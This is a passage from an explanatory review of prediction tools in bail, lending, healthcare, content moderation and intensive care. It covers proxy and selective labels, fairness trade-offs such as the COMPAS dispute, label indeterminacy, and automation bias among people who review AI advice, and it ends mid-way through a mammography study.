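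Developers can also check the measurement step by testing a model trained on one proxy against several other outcomes, or by working out how large the error in the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Another check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from a 2018 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which developers imagine that the model predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still be wrong. In bail, a model that predicted arrests perfectly would still miss every unsolved crime.

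Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, imagine perfect records of crime. These records would have no statistical bias, meaning they would match the world as it is. They would still have what the paper calls societal bias, because crime rates depend on social conditions and on what legislators choose to make a crime. More accurate records would therefore not end a dispute over societal bias.

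Researchers who run experiments on how people use a model's advice have mostly ignored these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such experiments, published between 2018 and about 2022. In 66, the researchers treated the proxy as the true outcome, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that the decision did not affect the outcome. The researchers did not try in any of the 72 to separate justified doubts about a model's target from algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. In most of these experiments, the well-informed reviewer in the table would be classed as algorithm-averse.

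### Arrests as a record of violent crime

Many researchers have tried to avoid the problem by predicting only arrests for violence, arguing that police have less discretion over these arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* tested this with police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

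| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders much more often than Black offenders. A reviewer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate crime by Black people would correct these figures in the wrong direction. For drug and traffic offences, which police find mainly by looking for them, the same paper cites ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested. The right correction depends on the crime, so no single correction works for a score that counts every new arrest alike.

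Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police in each place arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white one, which was enough to create a large gap in the state's figures. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

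The researchers offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data contain too little about whether witnesses cooperated to show which is right. They also include only crimes the police knew about, and a national survey estimated that victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

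A tool trained on arrests from both Tennessee cities would probably underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It could make a similar mistake about sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. A Memphis judge may well know that her city's police solve few assaults, but if that is true of everyone who comes before her, it doesn't help her decide which defendants are more dangerous. The finding is a reason to distrust a single statewide risk threshold, but it gives no reason to prefer either the judge or the tool in a particular case.

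The case for letting a human decide is stronger when the person affected can supply what the record lacks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that lenders' records of past repayment may cover only loans from formal institutions, although immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending. The fault is in the facts about an applicant, not in the outcome the lender predicts. An applicant can bring proof of informal repayments to a loan officer, who can correct the file if the bank lets her depart from the score. A defendant has no comparable way to correct a score that reflects how often police catch other people.

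### Cost in place of illness

Researchers can sometimes check a proxy against something closer to the real target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* for a widely used commercial tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. The health system automatically picked out patients with scores above the 97th percentile, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

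The cost predictions looked accurate by some measures. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A speaker at an event held by NIHCM, an American health policy foundation, said the Black patients had roughly 26 percent more chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

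The repair was to change the label to a more direct measure of medical need, which was possible because the health system already had data on patients' illnesses. This is much easier than repairing a bail tool, because hospitals diagnose patients regardless of how much is spent on their care, whereas courts have no separate record of who committed a crime.

With the original label, this case supports leaving the decision to the doctor. A doctor who can see that a patient is seriously ill has good reason to override a low score that reflects how little anyone has spent on her care. Once developers have changed the label, the case supports letting the system decide, because the correction also reaches patients whose doctors would not have noticed the problem.

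### When leaving a fact out helps

Developers who cannot replace a bad label can still choose which facts the model may use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that including every available fact can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, on the assumption that a useless fact does little harm and a useful one improves the prediction.

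In a constructed example, the average person in each of two areas commits four offences a year. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the heavily policed area and a quarter of those in the other. Ana lives in the heavily policed area and Ben in the other, and both had three arrests last year, which suggests about six offences by Ana and twelve by Ben. If people with unusual years tend to move halfway back towards the average, Ana will commit about five offences next year and Ben about eight. That means 2.5 expected arrests for Ana and 2 for Ben. A model that uses the area will correctly predict more arrests for Ana, but will rank her as the greater risk even though Ben is likely to commit more offences. A model that ignores the area will give them the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

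The general rule concerns a fact Z that developers might add to the facts X already in the model. Among people with the same X, Z may be associated with more of the proxy and less of the true outcome, or the reverse. If so, and if the forecast depends on Z in a straight line, leaving Z out makes the forecast of the true outcome more accurate. The proof starts from the average squared error of a forecast F for a true outcome Y,

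E[(F − Y)²] = E[Y²] + E[F²] − 2E[FY].

Adding Z does not change E[Y²], but it increases E[F²] because it makes the forecasts more spread out. The total error falls only if the extra spread follows Y closely enough to raise the last term by more than E[F²] rises. When the extra spread moves in the opposite direction from Y, as it does for Ana and Ben, the last term shrinks and the total error rises. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice is right and more facts generally help.

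Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had offended later, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler model had the higher AUC when people in heavily policed areas were assumed to offend less than others with the same age and record, and the model with location had the higher AUC when they were assumed to offend sufficiently more. Developers cannot tell from the arrest data which assumption is true, so they have to argue for one from what they know about policing and crime.

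In the health data, they could check the models against a measure of real need. They used an artificial version of Obermeyer's data set, made to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted cost, but one used all 150 available facts and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

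These results favour the system over a person who corrects it case by case. Developers can improve every later prediction by removing a few facts from the model's inputs, if they are right about how those facts relate to the true outcome. A judge who treats an address in a heavily policed area as a warning sign makes the mistake that the simpler model avoids.

### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

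In the best-known argument over a risk tool, both sides accepted arrests as the outcome without question. ProPublica's 2016 article on the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, reported a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Critics, including researchers at Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate bias. They argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that COMPAS met this standard because a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

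Both claims can be true of the same tool, as the example in the previous section showed. A little algebra gives the general rule. Take a group of N people, and let p be the share who have a new arrest. The tool fails to flag some of these people, and their share is the false negative rate, FNR. So the number of correct flags is

N × p × (1 − FNR).

Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who had no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

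FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In a hypothetical example, a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. Fifty percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second are arrested again.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
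| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, which is the kind of equality Northpointe defended. But among people who stay out of trouble, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second, which is the kind of inequality ProPublica reported. The formula shows that such an inequality must occur whenever PPV and FNR are equal across groups and p is not, unless the flags are never wrong or never right. Chouldechova (2017) established this conflict for tools like COMPAS in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar result.

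Suppose the developers want to lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent. If the same share of the tool's flags in that group are right as before, it will have to miss 74 percent of the people in the group who have a new arrest, up from 40 percent. To keep missing only 40 percent, it would need to predict well enough for 78 percent of its flags in that group to be right, compared with 60 percent in the second group.

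The choice of measure also affects what reviewers of these tools conclude. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2021 review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools were about equally valid across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found lower validity for defendants of colour. The review judged the tools by whether their flags were equally reliable across groups, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

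These figures change again if arrests are a poor record of crime. Suppose that, in the constructed example, police catch every offender in the first group but only three quarters of those in the second, and that being flagged doesn't affect anyone's chance of being caught. The second group then has 400 offenders, of whom the tool flagged 240. In that group, 80 percent of the people flagged are offenders, compared with 60 percent in the first group, and the false positive rate is 10 percent. The tool's flags are no longer equally accurate for both groups, which was Northpointe's standard, and the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica objected to has grown. A court that adjusted the tool to look fair when measured by arrests could therefore make it less fair when measured by crimes committed.

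The formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two groups, so a judge who is equally reliable about Black and white defendants will also have unequal error rates. The dispute is therefore no reason to prefer either the system or the person. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters more. A legislature or court can make that choice once for all cases, and the choice is easier to enforce on a tool with a published threshold than on judges who never write theirs down.

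### Labels that people disagree about

A crime happened whether or not anyone recorded or solved it, but some labels don't correspond to a fact of that kind. For example, to train a model that detects toxic comments, a company pays annotators to mark examples as toxic or acceptable. The annotators often disagree, and developers commonly take the majority vote and treat the other labels as mistakes.

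Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate mistakes from other reasons for disagreement. They start with a model in which every item has one true label. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t),

where μ is the true label, β is error that comes from the item being hard, ρ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, and σ is a passing lapse. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone, because either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. An annotator with medical training will be more reliable than others about vitamin D, whatever the day. Someone who is tired may give a wrong answer about Venus that she would have got right in the morning.

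The true label may differ from one annotator to another, as it may for hate speech. Asking the same annotators twice helps to distinguish such differences from noise. If they often change their answers, much of the disagreement is noise, and a majority vote will remove some of it. If each repeats the same answer but they still disagree with each other, they may be applying different standards.

Chew and colleagues tested their model on a task in which annotators judge how one sentence relates to another, and found evidence for every source of variation they proposed. They also offer a way to check whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth. Their test was about sentence meaning, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement over toxic comments comes from different values.

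Developers can preserve disagreement among annotators in several ways. For example, six of ten annotators might mark a comment as toxic because it contains a slur, while the other four, who belong to the group the slur refers to, read it as a joke between friends. A model trained on the majority vote learns only that the comment is toxic. If developers train it on the whole distribution of answers, it learns to predict that 60 percent of annotators would object. They can also train it to predict how each annotator would answer, so that a website can give more weight to members of that group. Gordon and colleagues developed a similar method in 2022, called jury learning, in which the developer chooses whose views the model should represent.

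If the company scored moderators against the majority label, a human moderator who agrees with the four annotators in the minority would be marked wrong every time. A model trained on majority votes would score well on the same comments, although nearly half of the annotators disagree with it. These scores are no reason to prefer either the model or the moderator, since another moderator might agree with the six annotators in the majority.

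When annotators mostly agree and their errors are random, as they might be about explicit threats, the system has the advantage over a person because it applies the shared standard more consistently. If annotators remain divided, neither has the advantage until the company decides whose standard applies. A model that retains the annotators' disagreement can at least show which comments divide people, unlike one trained on majority votes.

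## When past decisions hide the outcome

A court's crime records may be inaccurate, but when a defendant is jailed until trial, the court has no record at all of whether he would have missed a hearing if released. A bank likewise never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Both have only selective labels, meaning outcomes for just the people they released or lent to.

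De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the difficulty with two probabilities. Let X be the recorded facts about a defendant, let Y be 1 if he would have a new arrest after release, and let D be 1 if the judge releases him. A court that wants to know how risky a new defendant is needs

P(Y = 1 | X),

the chance of a new arrest among everyone with the same recorded facts. But the court's files contain Y only where D = 1, so a model trained on them learns

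P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1),

the chance among people with those facts whom a judge chose to release. The two are equal if judges went by the recorded facts alone, or by things that have nothing to do with risk. They differ if judges acted on private information that really does predict an arrest.

### Two explanations for the same records

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 defendants have identical files. At the hearing, the judge notices a warning sign in 200 of them that the file leaves out, such as hostility towards a witness. If released, 60 percent of those 200 would have a new arrest, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. The judge jails the 200 and releases the rest, of whom 80 have a new arrest. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate a 10 percent risk for anyone with this file. If the court then relied on the model and released all 1,000, there would be 80 + 120 = 200 new arrests,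 or 20 percent.

Suppose instead that the sign is unrelated to risk and all 1,000 defendants have a 10 percent risk. The judge jails the same 200 people, and again 80 of the 800 she releases have a new arrest.

| | If the sign predicts arrest | If the sign means nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests among the 800 released | 80 | 80 |
| Risk that the model learns | 10% | 10% |
| Jailed people who would have had a new arrest | 120 | 20 |
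| Jailed people who would not | 80 | 180 |
| True risk of all 1,000 | 20% | 10% |

The court's files contain only the top row, which is the same in both columns. Collecting a million more cases from this judge would not help. Testing the model on cases held back from training would not help either, because those cases also involve only people she released, and the model is perfectly calibrated for them in both columns.

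But the two columns support opposite answers about who should decide. If the sign predicts arrest, the judge has important information the system lacks, and replacing her with a model that releases everyone would raise the number of new arrests from 80 to 200. If the sign predicts nothing, she is jailing 180 people who would not have been arrested in order to prevent 20 arrests. Anyone who cites the files as proof that the model would do better, or that the judge already does, is assuming that one of the columns is correct.

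### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can sometimes get around this problem in courts that assign cases to judges at random. Two judges who each hear many of these cases will have defendants who are about equally risky on average. If one judge releases more people than the other, her records show what happened to some defendants her colleague would have jailed.

Suppose a more lenient judge gets another 1,000 defendants with the same file, 200 of whom show the sign. She jails only 100 of those 200 and releases the other 900 defendants. If the sign predicts arrest, 140 of the 900 will be arrested again (80 without the sign and 60 with it). If it means nothing, 90 will. The two explanations now produce different records, so the court can tell which one is wrong.

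Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what this comparison requires. The judges must differ in how readily they release people with the same recorded facts, and which judge a defendant gets must be unrelated to his risk and to anything relevant that the file omits. The second condition would fail if, say, the lenient judge sat at weekends, when the police brought in different people. It would also be a problem if she ordered closer supervision than her colleague, since that might change how the defendants she released behaved.

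Even with random assignment, the comparison doesn't automatically reveal everyone's risk. With two judges, the formula Chen and colleagues examine comes down to

(difference in new arrests per defendant assigned) / (difference in release rates).

In the example where the sign predicts arrest, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.80), or 60 percent. This is the risk of the extra 100 people whom the lenient judge released, all of whom showed the sign, while the risk of the whole group is 20 percent. The formula would give 20 percent if the lenient judge had released an extra 10 percent of the people with the sign and an extra 10 percent of those without it. In general, it assumes that the judges' difference in leniency is unrelated to the hidden part of a defendant's risk, which Chen and colleagues consider too strong an assumption. Judges who differ in leniency probably differ most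 over the defendants who worry them.

### The New York estimates

Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges in their 2018 study of bail in New York City. Supporters of automated decisions often cite the study's estimates. One of the study's methods, called contraction, starts with the people a lenient judge released and lets the model choose which of them to jail until the number still released matches that of a stricter judge.

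In the constructed example, the model would jail 100 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released. That would leave 800, as many as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of the remaining 800 was arrested again. If fewer than 80 were, the model's choices would have been better than the strict judge's. In this example they would be worse, because all the files are identical, so the model can only pick at random and about 124 arrests would remain. In a real court the files differ, which gives the model information to base its choices on.

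Contraction requires no guesses about outcomes, because the model only jails people whom a judge released. But it doesn't test a model that decides alone, because the lenient judge has already jailed the 100 people who worried her most, and the model's results benefit from her judgement.

The best-known New York figures, possible falls of up to 24.7 percent in crime or 41.9 percent in jailing, come from a policy simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues found that all categories of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. This partly answers the objection that judges care about more than the predicted outcome, since a judge who worries mainly about violence would also gain. But jailing 41.9 percent fewer people means releasing many whom the judges jailed, and the simulation has to estimate what they would have done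 because nobody observed it.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) revisited the New York judges with weaker assumptions. In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan points out that Kleinberg and colleagues compared one model with the pooled decisions of all the judges. Their conclusion that judges make mistakes therefore required assuming that a judge's aims don't change with the kind of defendant, that all judges have the same aims, and that private information doesn't vary from judge to judge.

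The last of these is easy to doubt. A lenient judge may release more people because she is better at judging who is safe to release. In that case, the people she releases are a poor guide to the people her strict colleague jails, and a model that performs well on her cases could do badly on his.

### Mistakes that private information cannot explain

Rambachan studied each judge separately and asked whether any private information, or any aims within stated limits, could justify the judge's decisions. The answer is always yes if every recorded fact may affect the judge's aims, or if no limits are assumed on what the people in jail might have done if released. In either case, any pattern of decisions could come from a judge who makes no mistakes.

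Rambachan therefore adds two restrictions. The first uses random assignment to limit how often the jailed defendants could have missed court if released. The second is that a judge may treat races differently out of prejudice but considers other facts, such as earlier missed hearings, only as evidence of risk. A researcher can then look for defendants whom the judge ranked in the wrong order.

A hypothetical judge releases some defendants with a history of missed hearings, and 45 percent of them miss court again. She also jails some defendants of the same race with clean records. Based on her colleagues' files, at most 25 percent of them would have missed court. If she had private information and used it well, the people she jailed would be riskier than the people she released. They are less risky, so she could have jailed some of the people she released, freed the same number of those she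 jailed, and had fewer missed hearings.

At least 20 percent of New York judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes of this kind. They reacted too little to the difference between defendants whose records predicted low risk and those whose records predicted high risk. The remaining judges may also have made mistakes that the test could not detect. The figure also depends on the assumption about judges' aims. A judge may jail a man with a clean record to keep him away from a partner he has threatened. She may be right about his chance of appearing in court, but the test could count her decision as a mistake if it treats the charge only as evidence of that chance.

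Rambachan then estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who made these mistakes, and scored both on a weighted average of missed court dates among released people and the share of people in jail. The missing outcomes were set at the worst values the data allowed. When the rule took over only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk where the judges went wrong, the result was never worse than the judges' own and up to 20 percent better. When it took over all of their decisions, the result depended on the weights, and for some it was up to 25 percent worse.

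This is better evidence for a limited rule than for full automation. One possible explanation is that judges learn something useful at the hearing about medium-risk defendants that a rule ignores. The estimates don't establish this, because they assume the worst case for people in jail and the true result could be better. But the finding that many judges make mistakes isn't enough to justify having the system decide every bail case.

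Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that other comparisons between algorithms and people have had mixed results. Experiments can give algorithms and people the same task, but they leave out much of what a real judge sees. Studies of court records use real decisions, but researchers have to make assumptions about what the people in jail would have done if released.

### A range in place of a single figure

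Researchers who don't want to guess the missing outcomes can calculate the range of answers that the data allow. In the constructed example, 80 of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants were arrested again after release. The risk for the whole group is between 8 percent, if none of the 200 in jail would have been arrested again, and 28 percent, if all of them would have been.

The lenient judge's files narrow this down. If the sign predicts arrest, she has 140 new arrests and 100 people in jail, so the risk is between 14 and 24 percent. Both judges drew from the same pool, so the true figure must lie in both ranges. That rules out the model's estimate of 10 percent, even though nobody knows what the 100 people she jailed would have done.

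A range can get narrower still if researchers are willing to limit how different the jailed and released people are. Let μ be the risk among released people, j the share of people in jail, and δ the difference in risk between jailed and released people with the same file. Then

risk of the whole group = μ + j × δ.

For the strict judge, μ is 10 percent and j is 20 percent. If the jailed people's risk is 0 to 50 percentage points higher than the released people's, the risk of the whole group is between 10 and 20 percent.

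*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2024) uses limits on δ to build and test prediction models. The limits may come from the random assignment of judges or from a related outcome that is available for everyone. For instance, a lender might know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another form of credit.

The researchers tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Which applicants counted as high risk changed considerably with the limits they assumed. When they ignored hidden differences between borrowers and other applicants, a credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income people than for lower-income people. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear. A bank and its critics who disagree about the missing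 outcomes can at least discuss whether differences of that size are believable.

Some conclusions hold whatever the unobserved outcomes would have been. Suppose a court releases 90 of 100 people with identical files and jails the other ten, and 72 of those released miss a hearing. Even if all ten in jail would have appeared, 72 percent of the group would have missed court. A rule predicting that people with this file will appear is therefore wrong more often than one predicting they won't.

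Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this idea for disputes about discrimination, which are often about whether a fairer rule of similar accuracy exists. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by how close the groups are in the share of people who get each decision. When the data show that an existing yes-or-no rule cannot be among the best available, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. An official could then reject the old rule without settling the dispute about the missing data. The work is still theoretical, and applications to real data are in preparation.

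At other times the range includes the decision threshold. If a court jails people whose risk is above 20 percent, a range of 14 to 24 percent is not enough to decide whether to jail someone. The court can ask a judge or a system for a single figure, but that figure rests on an assumption unless the judge or system has further information.

### When every expert makes the same decision

Comparing judges works only for defendants whom some judge releases. People arrested for murder in New Hampshire, for instance, may be ineligible for release before trial. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no judge has records of what such people do when released. A model can still score them, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of defendants.

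De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts in these cases. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. Where it predicts less than a 5 percent chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome, they fill in the outcome the experts evidently expected.

The researchers tested this on reports to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers chose which reports to investigate, and the researchers knew whether a child went into care outside the home within 730 days only if the report was investigated. Filling in labels made little difference to the model's overall accuracy, probably because the workers were seldom that confident in dismissing a report. The researchers then changed the data so that the workers were right about every report they dismissed with confidence.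 A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated reports would not have revealed this.

The altered data show how a model can fail without its developers noticing. The researchers built in the assumption that expert agreement is a good label, so the data aren't evidence that this is true of real experts. Experts may also agree because they share a misconception, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. In intensive care, acting on a shared misconception can destroy the evidence against it.

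### Patients whose recovery nobody can know

Every year American hospitals admit more than 150,000 people after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, many of them in a coma. Families usually continue life support if doctors think the patient has a good chance of waking, but most withdraw it if doctors see no chance, and the patient dies.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients from one American academic medical centre. For 1,026 of them, treatment continued and the records show whether they recovered, meaning they could follow spoken commands and left hospital alive. The other 1,650, or 61.7 percent, died after doctors withdrew life support, and no further investigation can establish whether they would have recovered. The researchers call this problem label indeterminacy. Some labels are unknowable, and developers have no principled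 way to choose between methods of estimating them.

The researchers had expert estimates of a kind few developers get. An international panel of 38 leading specialists had reviewed patients who died after treatment was withdrawn and estimated their chances if it had continued. Each specialist separately rated these chances on a seven-point scale, from no chance of waking to more likely than not. The study used the 1,428 cases with ratings from three specialists. In many of these cases, at least one specialist thought the patient had substantial potential to recover.

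Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that handled the missing outcomes differently. The table covers seven of them. Its last column shows the share of the 1,650 patients whose chance of recovery the model would still estimate at 1 percent or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment.

| Treatment of the missing outcomes | Main assumption | AUC where the outcome is known | Chance of 1% or less |
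|---|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | They resemble patients who stayed on treatment | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to treated patients who resemble them | Some patients of every kind stay on treatment, and the records contain everything relevant to the decision | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | Doctors were always right to withdraw treatment | 0.925 | 52.0% |
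| Copy the outcome of the most similar treated patient | A sufficiently similar patient exists | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three specialists' ratings | Every rating deserves equal weight | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most hopeful rating | The most hopeful specialist is right | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use ratings only if all three specialists put the chance at 1% or less, with extra weight as in the second row | Specialists are right when they agree | 0.921 | 42.7% |

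Of the other three models, one averaged the ratings, one used them only where the specialists broadly agreed, and one followed the method in the last row without the extra weight. All ten models had an AUC between 0.921 and 0.927 for patients with known outcomes, and the differences were not statistically significant. A hospital using the usual test to choose between them would have no reason to prefer any of them. But one model would put more than half of the 1,650 patients at or below the threshold, while another would put fewer than one in a hundred there.

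For 323 patients, or 19.6 percent of those with unknown outcomes, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1 percent or less while another put it above 10 percent. Rescaling the scores wouldn't remove the conflict, because the models also ranked patients differently. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third of at least one model's ranking and in the top third of at least one other's. The model that used the most hopeful rating gave one patient a chance of over 70 percent, while the model that copied similar patients gave less than 5 percent. For another patient, the second model's estimate was the higher of the two.

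The 19.6 percent figure depends partly on which models one considers credible, since a single outlier among the ten can create a conflict. The model that assumes the doctors were always right and the one that copies similar patients conflict over 203 patients, and there are good reasons to doubt both. The researchers also converted each rating to the top of its range, so "small chance", which meant 5 to 10 percent, counted as 10 percent. As a result, the models that use the panel's ratings predict somewhat better outcomes than the specialists did.

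But dropping the weakest methods would not solve the problem. One method uses the panel's most hopeful rating, and another uses only unanimous pessimism from the same panel. Without the extra weighting, these two still conflict over 61 patients. The ten models also differed more on patients with unknown outcomes than on the others. The conflicts therefore go beyond the ordinary variation researchers found between equally accurate models in the Catalan prison tool.

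### Predictions that make themselves true

When a judge jails a defendant, the court's records obviously can't show how he would have behaved on release. The missing outcome is harder to notice when doctors withdraw life support, because the hospital records the patient's death like any other. Schoeffer and colleagues describe the assumption that such patients would not have recovered as ubiquitous in biomedical research. A developer who makes this assumption trains the model partly on the doctors' own forecasts of who would recover.

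Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with a certain test result would wake if treatment continued, but doctors believe that almost none would. They withdraw treatment from 90 of the first 100 patients, including nine who would have woken. The other ten stay on treatment, and one wakes. The hospital's records show one recovery in 100, so a model trained on them predicts a 1 percent chance of recovery. The hospital then withdraws treatment from the next 100 such patients, and all of them die. Ten would have woken, but the records seem to confirm the prediction, and retraining the model on all 200 patients lowers its estimate to 0.5 percent.

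A doctor who always advises withdrawing treatment after that test result can make the same mistake without a model, because she never sees such a patient wake up. So the danger of self-fulfilling predictions is not in itself a reason to prefer the doctor. The danger is greater when many hospitals share a system, because one hospital's mistaken belief could then affect patients elsewhere whose doctors would have continued treatment.

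Patients can take several days to wake, so a hospital that continued treatment for longer would learn what happens to some of the patients it now stops treating. Its records would be useful in the same way as a lenient judge's, although patients don't reach hospitals at random. But people who will never wake would spend longer in intensive care, and their families would wait longer.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers predict something they can observe instead. A system could report how specialists have assessed similar patients, or whether they agreed, and a hospital could seek a second opinion where specialists or models conflict. Developers could check these predictions against specialists' actual assessments. But if specialists are too pessimistic about some patients, a system that accurately predicts their opinions will reproduce their pessimism. Doctors therefore need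 to know that its figure describes expert opinion, not the patient's chance of waking.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to judge how well doctors use a system's advice. If a doctor overrides a forecast of no recovery and treatment continues, the hospital can see whether the patient wakes. If she accepts the forecast and the family withdraws treatment, nobody finds out whether she should have overridden it.

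## Whether people notice wrong advice

When an AI system only advises, the person making the decision has to catch its mistakes. Psychologists were testing whether people do this long before language models could give diagnoses, and they found two kinds of failure, both included in the term "automation bias". A doctor who prescribes a drug because the system wrongly recommended it makes an error of commission. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, because the doctor has no recommendation to check and nothing else prompts her to look at the case again.

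### Why people stop checking

Much of the early research was about aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer that monitored the gauges for them and was usually right. These students responded to 59 percent of the events the computer failed to report, while students without a computer responded to 97 percent of the same events. Students with the computer also followed wrong instructions from it, even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always accurate.

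Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments of this kind and traced the errors partly to divided attention. People doing several things at once neglect the task that a machine is already doing. Both experts and novices do this, and it can be a sensible use of time. If a doctor takes five minutes to check each recommendation and the system is wrong in one case out of ten, she spends an average of 50 minutes for every error she finds. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, she spends more than eight hours.

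Trust also grows with each correct answer, sometimes faster than the evidence justifies. Wachter discusses a question from Michelle Mello about a physician who has learned to trust an AI that was right the last 20 times. But a system that is wrong in one case out of 20 has about a 36% chance of giving 20 right answers in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Another explanation is that people tend to put less effort into a job when they share responsibility for it, and they may treat a computer as someone they share it with. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed shared responsibility in a related way, by using a risk score to shift the blame for a decision to the tool.

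Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Paying a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Kentucky's requirement that judges give a reason for departing from the default may discourage them in the same way.

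### Wrong ratings and unmarked cancers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested for errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The second and third columns of the table show the results as given in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis. The last column combines them for the 40 mammograms.

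| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

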